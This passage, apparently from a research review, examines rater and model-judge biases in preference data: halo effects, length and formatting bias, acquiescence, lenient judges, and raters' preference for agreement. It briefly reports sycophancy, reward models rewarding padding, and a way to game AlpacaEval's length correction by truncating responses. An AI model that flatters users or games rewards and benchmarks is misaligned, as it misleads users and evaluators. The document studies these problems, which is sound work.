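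The researchers' percentages are rough, because the 300 responses were spread across five instructions, leaving around 60 for each rate, and because the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the gap for authoritative responses is too large for a few disputed cases to explain. Its cause is less clear. A confident tone may have made false claims look true, or it may have given annotators no reason to look anything up. Two of the instructions varied the complexity of the language, which might also suggest expertise, but this made little difference to the number of errors that crowdworkers reported.

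The models in this experiment date from 2023. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to current error rates. The effect may matter more now, because the remaining errors are harder to find.

### An audit of twelve model judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli tested model judges for halo. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays, three times each. The essays comprised 977 practice answers in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the main data. Student essays differ from AI responses, but ASAP includes ratings that most preference data lack. Two trained people independently scored every essay, and they also scored separate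 traits for two of the essay sets.

The Portuguese essays receive a score on each of five competencies. To allow for true quality, the audit fitted a model in which the odds of a judge giving score *k* rather than the next score down depend on the essay and the judge:

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here θ is the overall quality of the essay, α is the severity of the judge and δ is the difficulty of the competency. The other two terms adjust for which of the three repetitions the score came from and for how hard it is to reach score *k*. The model has a separate term for severity because the judges differed widely in how harshly they scored.

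The model gives an expected score for each combination of judge, essay and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. If a judge scores many essays higher than expected on grammar, and scores those same essays higher than expected on argument and use of evidence, the residuals for different competencies correlate. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all ten pairs of competencies.

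The judges' mean residual halo was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some of this may not be rating error. The statistical model gives each essay only one overall quality, so if an essay is especially strong in two related areas, such as grammar and vocabulary, even a perfect judge's ratings will have correlated residuals.

Each Portuguese essay had only one set of human scores, with no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore compared the judges with the trained raters of the two English essay sets that had trait scores, sets 7 and 8. The raters' halo figures were 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean exceeded the pooled figure by 0.116, just above the study's preset margin of 0.10. On this first comparison, the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people.

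### Why the second comparison came out differently

In the first comparison, the judges and the human raters scored different essays on different competencies. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all of their scores for each essay set.

| Comparison | Residual halo of judges | Residual halo of human raters |
|---|---|---|
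| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on English essays | Mean 0.26, range 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 (set 7) and 0.26 (set 8) |
| Everyone on English set 7 | Median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Everyone on English set 8 | Median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge now showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The reversal came mainly from the human figures, which rose sharply even though the raters and essays were the same. The judges' figures changed little overall.

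They rose because the estimate of true quality had changed. In the first comparison, Sunkavalli fitted a model to the human scores alone, so each essay's estimated quality came from two people. If one of them liked an essay and raised every trait score, much of that impression probably went into the estimate rather than the residuals. In the second comparison, eleven judges and two people contributed to the estimate, so one person's impression had little influence on it and showed up in the residuals. The judges' scores had come from a large panel in both comparisons, so the first comparison was probably unfair to them.

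The second comparison may overstate the halo effect in people's ratings. With eleven model judges and only two people, estimated quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. If the judges all underrate an essay, a person who recognizes its quality will give it higher scores than expected on several traits, and this will look like halo. Shared errors are likely, since Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that model judges agreed more with one another than with human labels in all seven of their datasets with graded criteria.

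Model judges do show residual halo, but Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that they show more of it than trained people do, and regards the question as open. The second comparison was not in the registered plan. Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the first result, and acknowledges that it might not have been run if the first result had favoured the judges.

The audit also limited judges to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so they couldn't reason before scoring. But reasoning may not solve the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of judging with rubrics, cites work in which judges mixed up separate criteria and larger reasoning models were more prone to do so.

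### Scoring each quality separately

In the audit's main runs, each judge gave all five competency scores in one reply, so its first scores could influence the later ones. Sunkavalli tested a remedy on 125 of the Portuguese essays by having the six cheapest judges score one competency per call, without seeing their other scores. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

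Separate calls also remove the criteria-order effect that Xu and colleagues measured. They can't remove all halo, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time, and polished sentences can affect its score for argument. This test was exploratory and covered only cheap models, so the size of the reduction may differ elsewhere.

Reducing halo does not guarantee more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had three model judges score one criterion at a time and also whole rubrics at once, then compared the results with nine sets of human judgments. They preferred separate judgments, partly because of the research on halo, but their main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared errors were the same either way. Judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, but they found that the cost rises by much less.

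Rating each quality separately is harder with people than with models. A new call to a model starts with no memory of the previous one, but an annotator who rates clarity today and accuracy tomorrow may remember liking the response. Assigning each quality to a different annotator avoids this but requires more people to read every response. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators, but they expect these measures to reduce the problem only partly.

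### What a single label hides

Many developers collect only one overall preference per pair, so they have no separate ratings to correlate and cannot calculate residual halo from the data. The halo still affects the label, because a rater who assumes a confident response is accurate will prefer it for that assumed accuracy.

The reward model then learns the combined effect. Let *a* be the true accuracy of a response and *s* its assertiveness. Suppose raters perceive accuracy as a + hs, where h is the strength of the halo, and also like assertiveness for its own sake with weight w. The score that best fits their choices is

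r = a + (h + w)s.

Suppose assertiveness has a weight of 0.3 from the halo effect (h) and 0.2 from raters' taste for it (w), for a total of 0.5. Between two equally accurate responses that differ by one unit of assertiveness, raters will choose the more assertive one 62% of the time, compared with 55% if they had the same taste but no halo. A developer can estimate only the sum of h and w from overall labels. With separate accuracy ratings and an independent check of the facts, the developer could estimate h and correct for it. The same problem arises with length, which raters may also take as a sign of quality.

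Overall scores also give some qualities less weight than a developer might expect. When Hosking and colleagues used specific errors to predict overall ratings given by a separate group of annotators, refusals lowered the ratings most and factual errors had much less effect. Annotators who had first checked each response for errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. Asking about separate qualities first can therefore change the overall rating, much as an earlier survey question can change a later answer.

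Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) later tested, in *Averaging Bias*, how a single verdict hides mistakes within a response. Benchmarks of AI-written summaries often ask people to label a whole summary faithful or unfaithful, under a rule that one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. The researchers had five model judges label every sentence in four such benchmarks. They compared the human labels with the lowest sentence score, which follows the rule, and with the average, which can stay high despite an occasional error. On two benchmarks the average matched the human labels better for all five judges, and on the other two it did so for three of the five.

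Mistakes by the judges could produce this pattern, since one false alarm changes the lowest score much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample by hand and found the judges accurate enough for the comparison. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that people had labeled "faithful", and found that 61 were unfaithful. The good sentences may have made the bad ones look credible, which would be a halo effect, but annotators may also have missed the errors or decided to overlook them. A single label per summary doesn't show which explanation is right. A model judge that passes summaries with the same errors will also agree with these labels more often than one that applies the rule.

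## Length and formatting bias

Length bias means favouring a longer response beyond what its content justifies. Formatting bias is the same tendency for headers, bold text and lists. Both are harder to measure than position bias. Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of two responses without changing their content, but making a response longer usually adds content.

### Looking for a survey counterpart

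Satisfaction surveys ask about experiences such as a hospital stay or a course, so they have no direct equivalent of the length of a text. A possible survey counterpart to length bias is the halo effect. A rater who sees at a glance that an AI response is long and neatly laid out may assume that it is also thorough and accurate. If so, length should raise ratings even on qualities it does not improve.

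PRIMEAPE allows a rough test for a halo effect, because its annotators compared each pair of responses on five criteria. Mikhailov and colleagues report that annotators favoured the longer response in 67.8% of comparisons on overall quality, 65.4% on relevance and 57.2% on truthfulness. A longer response may well be more relevant, since it has room to cover more of the request. It has no obvious advantage in truthfulness, because each extra claim could be wrong, so the preference for longer responses on that criterion weakly suggests a halo effect. But response length also varied by model. In Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 229 words, while the averages for the other four models were between 104 and 145. Annotators who found GPT-4o-mini more truthful would therefore have appeared to favour length.

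In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. As in Hosking and colleagues' study, obvious faults lowered ratings more than factual errors did, which is also consistent with a halo effect.

The other candidate comes from research on teaching. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor, introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox, give a lively lecture on game theory and medical education. The lecture was largely contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, but the audience of psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators mostly rated it favourably.

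The study had no comparison lecture with real content, so it could not show how much the delivery contributed. Later experiments varied content and expressiveness separately. In a 1982 review of these experiments, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry found that expressiveness affected ratings far more than test scores, while content affected test scores more than ratings. Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed one of the experiments the same year. Among students with an incentive to learn, expressiveness mainly raised ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and ratings of their knowledge varied with the content. In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new students, who enjoyed it but did not believe they had learned from it.

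The Dr. Fox lecture resembles a padded response, which is long but has little content. Most long responses are not padded, so the halo effect is a closer match for length bias in general. The later lecture experiments are still a useful model, because researchers also have to vary length separately from content to isolate its effect.

### Length in early RLHF

People often merge three claims about length: that longer responses win more often, that they win because they contain more information, and that they win because of length alone. Anyone can check the first by counting labels, but the other two are possible explanations for it. The difference between them matters because a developer may welcome a preference for informative answers but not a preference for length alone, which rewards padding.

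Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, gave early evidence that length matters in RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and pairs in which a language model wrote one response to be more helpful than the other (RLCD). Always picking the longer response would have matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The labels favored longer responses only modestly, but on WebGPT the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and training with that reward model raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230.

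To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted responses by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so almost all of the gain came from longer responses. The within-bin gain was 27% of the overall gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting responses were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is the least certain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same bins. In a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, the within-bin share was 15%.

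Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the ordinary reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%.

Language models simulated the annotators in these comparisons, so a bias toward length in those models could have produced the wins, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the kept responses averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on the length formula, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had also changed something else about the responses, perhaps making them more descriptive.

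The difference in length is much smaller in another set of human labels, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a large collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that the preferred responses were on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones. Such a small average could result from opposite preferences that partly cancel out, for instance for detailed help with ordinary requests and short refusals of harmful ones.

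### People and model judges on the same pairs

In PRIMEAPE, people and model judges compared the same responses, so the results show whether the judges favour length more than people do. The model judges saw each pair in both orders, and the table gives averages over the five criteria.

| Language | People favoured the longer response | Judges favoured the longer response | Gap in points | Gap without three weak judges |
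|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +8.1 | +10.7 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 | +10.8 |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +8.9 | +9.7 |
| Average | 60.2% | 64.9% | +4.7 | +6.5 |

In Hindi and Yoruba, the judges favoured length slightly less than people did, probably because weak judges made errors rather than because they were less biased towards length. A judge that chose at random would pick the longer response half the time, so it would look less biased than people wherever people favour length. The negative gaps disappear in the last column, which leaves out three small models that often failed to give a valid verdict.

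Ties distort the comparison in the other direction. They pull the adjusted percentages towards 50%, and human annotators declared them far more often than the judges did. On naturalness in French, for example, annotators declared a tie in 95% of pairs, and the judges' share for the longer response was 12.6 points higher than theirs. On relevance in French, annotators favoured the longer response in 78.8% of comparisons, and the judges' share was 10.5 points lower. The comparison is fairer on overall quality, where annotators declared few ties. The judges favoured the longer response in 71.0% of those comparisons and annotators in 67.8%, a gap of 3.2 points.

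The gap on overall quality depends on how much the two responses differ in length. It was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than a quarter and +9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. The gap also depends on the judge. Averaged over all criteria, it was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

When annotators called a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The judges may have favored length itself, or they may have rewarded extra content that annotators thought too slight to matter. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their data, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

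### More content or only more words

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) separates informativeness from length for judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly explains that the image doesn't show it, while the other gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image didn't show one.

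To measure this tendency, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared judges' accuracy on pairs where people had preferred that answer with their accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the other. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first group and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 points. Sorting the pairs by length instead gave a gap of 33 points.

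The informativeness gap shrank when the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, but it was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 across four judges and two benchmarks. Much of these judges' apparent preference for length is therefore a preference for detail, including false detail. The size of the gap depends on what GPT-4o classified as informative. The pairs in which people preferred the plainer answer may also be harder, since the judge has to notice an error.

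Isolating the effect of length requires rewriting responses to change their length without changing their quality. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this with JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for twelve biases. The researchers sampled pairs from the NVIDIA preference data and used a language model to shorten the response people had preferred and lengthen the one they had rejected. To test formatting, they removed attractive layout from the preferred response and added it to the other. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then compared the rewritten responses, and the researchers kept only the pairs where its choice still matched the original human label.

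Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before it).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, judged about 258 of the 291 length pairs correctly before the rewrite. It judged about 29 of those incorrectly afterwards, a rate of 11.2%. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three other prompted models and three reward models.

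| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted model | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted model | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | Prompted model | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted model | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 21.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 35.2% |

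Formatting deserves as much attention as length, at least for reward models, because six of the seven in the study were more sensitive to formatting. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of either bias. Before the rewrite, the Skywork model and the last model in the table were both right on about 84% of the length pairs, but the rewrite reversed more than twice as many of the last model's correct choices.

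These rates partly reflect instability, because any rewrite can change a close verdict. Zhou and colleagues also counted verdicts that changed from wrong to right. For the Skywork model, across all the biases they tested, 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Most other judges showed a much clearer imbalance.

Only 291 of the 500 sampled length pairs survived the filtering, the fewest for any of the twelve biases. Shortening a good answer probably did remove useful content in some pairs, but Gemini-2.5-Pro may have rejected others because length swayed its own verdict, and losing those pairs would make the test too easy. People did not rate the rewritten pairs, so the test cannot show whether judges are more sensitive to length than humans. However, a separate controlled comparison found that reward models preferred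 padded answers more than people did.

### Predicting the result at equal length

Evaluators can also leave the responses as they are and estimate what would have happened at equal length. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a model judge compare each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's preferences with the formula

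P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and Δ is the length of its response minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The function tanh levels off for large values, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ is the effect of length for this model. In the last term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

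After fitting the formula, evaluators set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own standard responses, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. After the correction, those win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

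Arena's visitors also favoured longer responses, and its ranking did not yet correct for this. If the judge had favoured length only as much as the visitors did, correcting the judge's ranking alone should have made the two rankings less alike. They became more alike, which suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07).

A developer could exploit a simple version of the correction by cutting a model's responses down to a few characters, except where the full response is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would have done well at full length. In a test with GPT-4's responses, this method produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate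 to 12.2%.

Telling a model to write longer or shorter responses can still change its corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers did this with one model, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. The correction may have missed some of the judge's bias, or the longer responses may have been better.

### Style terms in Arena's rankings

The Arena site applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with many users' experience. Its answer was to add style to the Bradley–Terry model:

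P(first response wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

Each z is the standardised difference between the two responses in one feature, and each β is the effect of that feature on the vote. Arena controls for the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. Adding these controls changed the ranking, and length had the largest effect of the four.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the list. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, because users might vote against a slow response whatever it contains.

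To see how the correction works, suppose length is the only feature and model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so the log-odds are ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A's responses are typically one standardised unit longer than B's, and the length coefficient estimated from votes across the whole site is β = 0.25. The difference in scores is then 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so A would win about 54% of votes if the responses were equally long. Without the correction, the ranking would be based on the full 60%.

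### Removing quality along with length

The correction assumes that β measures only bias. Voters may also prefer longer responses for what they contain, in which case

β = q + w,

where q is the effect of the useful content that usually comes with greater length, and w is the effect of length alone. As with assertiveness, the votes reveal only the sum. Suppose that q is 0.15 and w is 0.10 in the example. An unbiased ranking would subtract only w, leaving A with a score advantage of 0.31 and a predicted 58% of votes. The corrected figure of 54% is further from this than the uncorrected 60%. More generally, subtracting all of β brings the score difference closer to the truth only if length alone accounts for more than half of it.

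Comparing a model's longer responses with its own shorter ones in the regression does not solve this problem. A model may write more on prompts where it has more to contribute, so its longer responses may also be better. Arena acknowledges the same difficulty with its sentiment control, because the analysis is observational and a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

Singhal and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove length bias from training data. They discarded pairs until preferred responses were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by the same amounts. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some loss was inevitable because the test labels also favoured longer responses, and the new model could no longer use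 length to predict them. It also had less data to learn from.

On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Yet the language model trained with the balanced reward model beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons, with responses averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. So lower agreement with biased labels does not always mean worse responses. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation with length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

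Preferences may still reflect something other than substance after a correction for length and layout. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A judge can also reward an authoritative tone or invented detail, and Arena's four features include neither.

Many requests do not make clear how long a good answer should be. For new evaluations, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a length limit in the prompt. Raters then have a reason to mark down responses that exceed the limit, and can compare the rest on how well they use the same space. This suits tests whose prompts are written by researchers, but not Arena, where visitors bring their own questions and seldom specify a length.

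## Acquiescence and the preference for agreement

A computer can measure a response's length and layout from the text alone, but measuring agreement also requires knowing the rater's opinion, because the same response can support one rater's view and contradict another's.

Acquiescence is a survey respondent's tendency to say yes or agree, whatever the statement. In sycophancy, an AI system inappropriately agrees with or flatters the user. Raters don't do the agreeing here, but they encourage it if they give better labels to responses that share their views.

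Acquiescence closely resembles agreeableness bias, the tendency of model judges to accept incorrect outputs as correct. Raters' habit of rewarding agreement has a looser parallel in surveys. One explanation of acquiescence is that respondents defer to an interviewer who seems to have authority. If so, the respondent resembles a sycophantic assistant, and the interviewer resembles the rater. But interviewers don't grade answers, so surveys have nothing quite like a rater who scores an answer higher for being agreeable.

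Acquiescence, a habit of saying yes, also requires a statement to accept. Raters can answer yes to "Is this response correct?" but not to "Which response is better?", so acquiescence should distort ratings of single responses and have little effect on pairwise comparisons, whereas a preference for agreement can affect both.

### Reversed items in surveys

Survey researchers detect acquiescence by asking about the same opinion in opposite wordings. A patient who agrees both that a doctor explains things well and that the doctor explains things badly is probably agreeing out of habit.

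*Effects of acquiescent response set on patient satisfaction ratings* (Ware, 1978) analysed three patient satisfaction surveys with 1,280 respondents. Between 40% and 60% of them showed some acquiescence, but only 2% to 10% showed a noteworthy amount. Acquiescence made patients look more satisfied on favourably worded items and less satisfied on unfavourably worded ones.

A simple model shows why mixing the two wordings helps. Let *s* be a patient's satisfaction and *a* their tendency to agree. A favourable item measures s + a. An unfavourable item measures −s + a, which becomes s − a once the researcher reverses the scoring. The average of the two scores is *s*, and half their difference is *a*. Ware found that scores from balanced scales were almost free of the bias.

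Acquiescence was strongest among people with less education or income, so it also distorted comparisons between groups. Suppose the less educated group is more satisfied by *g* and more acquiescent by *h*. Favourable items will show a difference of *g* + *h*, and unfavourable items *g* − *h*. In Ware's example, favourable items overstated the difference between education groups and unfavourable items showed none. In this model, unfavourable items show no difference when *h* equals *g*, and favourable items then show twice the true difference.

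Acquiescence can also be mistaken for a halo effect, since respondents who agree with every favourable item make those items correlate. Balanced wording, which mixes favourable and unfavourable items, separates the two because a patient showing a halo effect agrees with the praise and rejects the criticism, while an acquiescent patient agrees with both.

Acquiescence may be weaker online. Zena (2021) gave a personality test to 703 people in the United States. Half saw the answers listed from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the other half saw them in reverse. Average agreement in the two groups was 0.36 and 0.32 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the difference was not significant, so people were not simply picking the first acceptable option. They agreed much more with flattering descriptions of themselves than with unflattering ones. After Zena adjusted for this difference and for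 the order of the options, the remaining tendency to agree was 0.2 points. Zena suggests that an anonymous online survey puts little social pressure on people to agree.

Annotators also work online without an interviewer, so their ratings should contain little acquiescence if deference is its main cause. They could contain a lot if the main cause is satisficing, because checking a long response takes effort. A developer could measure the acquiescence by asking half of the annotators whether a response is correct and the other half whether it is wrong.

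### Language models as respondents

Models learn from text written by people, so they might have learned people's tendency to say yes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this with five models on questions about legal texts. Braun cites an estimate that the effect in people is about 10%.

The neutral version of each question asked the model to name one of two answers, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. An acquiescent model should choose "valid" more often in the yes/no and "agree" versions than in the neutral one, and less often in the "disagree" version, where yes means the clause is not valid. The table shows how often each model's answer amounted to choosing the first option, calculated from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English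 questions.

| Model | Neutral choice | Yes/no question | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The yes/no and "agree" versions support this, since all five models accepted the first option less often than in the neutral version. The "disagree" version does not support it, because "no" there means accepting the first option. A model that leaned towards "no" should have accepted that option more often than in the neutral version, but all five accepted it less often. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times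 each model picked the second option in the neutral version, even though "no" now stood for the first.

When the meaning was held constant, the models moved towards rejecting the first option in every version, which is neither acquiescence nor a simple habit of saying no. Perhaps the models apply a label more strictly when the question singles it out. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and tried only one wording of each version. The direction of the shift could change with another prompt or with non-legal texts.

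### Judges that accept wrong answers

Model judges can still accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), fourteen models judged feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Feedback was invalid if it gave incorrect advice or referred to code the student had not written. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

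Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. When 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is correct about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give an accuracy of only 82%, while a judge that accepted everything would score 92.5%.

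A judge may accept invalid feedback because it cannot tell good from bad or because it is lenient. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes/no decisions, separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of quality, that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and that the judge accepts any item above some threshold. Then

P(accept a valid item) = Φ(b + D/2) and P(accept an invalid item) = Φ(b − D/2),

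where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *D* is how well the judge tells valid from invalid items, and *b* is its leniency. Rates of 96% and 25% give D = 1.08 and b = 1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give D = 1.07 and b = 0.45. On this model, Gemini 2.5 Pro is no better than such a judge at telling valid feedback from invalid. It is only less lenient. A judge with the same discrimination and no leniency would accept 71% of the valid items and reject 71% of the invalid ones, so leniency explains much of the low rejection rate, but weak discrimination also matters.

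Some leniency is reasonable when most items are valid. A judge that can't distinguish valid items from invalid ones well is most accurate when it accepts nearly everything. But this leniency is harmful when the developer uses the judge to find the invalid items.

All the prompts asked whether feedback was "valid" or "invalid", so the study can't show whether judges would also accept a claim that the feedback was wrong. Without that reversal, "agreeableness bias" describes the judges' errors but doesn't explain them. The judges also overlooked many of the same errors, and all fourteen missed about a quarter of the invalid feedback. The study doesn't compare the judges with ordinary human raters, because it used the experts' labels as the correct answers. But people can be similarly lenient. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the factual errors in confidently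 worded responses.

### Correcting a lenient judge

Taking a majority vote among several judges does little to correct leniency if all of them are lenient. In Jain and colleagues' data, a majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto rule, which rejected an item whenever at least four of the fourteen judges objected, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. After the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the veto rule's estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points for any of the six models. The largest error for the majority vote was 4.8 points.

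The researchers also corrected the estimate directly. If a model's feedback is valid with probability *g*, and a judge accepts valid items at rate *v*⁺ and rejects invalid ones at rate *v*⁻, the judge will accept a share

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻).

Solving for *g* gives the true share of valid feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% accepts 94% of a model's feedback. Then g = (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in *P* changes *g* by almost five points, which makes the correction unreliable for a single judge. Jain and colleagues therefore combined all fourteen judges and used human labels to estimate the judges' rates.

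With human labels for five of the six models, the method estimated the remaining model's share of valid feedback with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. The shares were fairly easy to predict because five of the six were between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five would have missed by about 2.3 points. Without any human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points.

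This correction is useful for comparing models but not for repairing training labels, because it estimates how many accepted items are invalid without identifying which ones.

### Agreement with the user's beliefs

A rater who rewards agreement may recognise errors perfectly well when they have no opinion of their own. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first detailed evidence that human preference labels favour such agreement. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human label with the formula

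P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of labels it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points, so the labels tended to favour agreement but did not always do so. They also favoured truthful responses. GPT-4 supplied all the features, so any mistakes it made in recognising agreement or truth would affect the weights.

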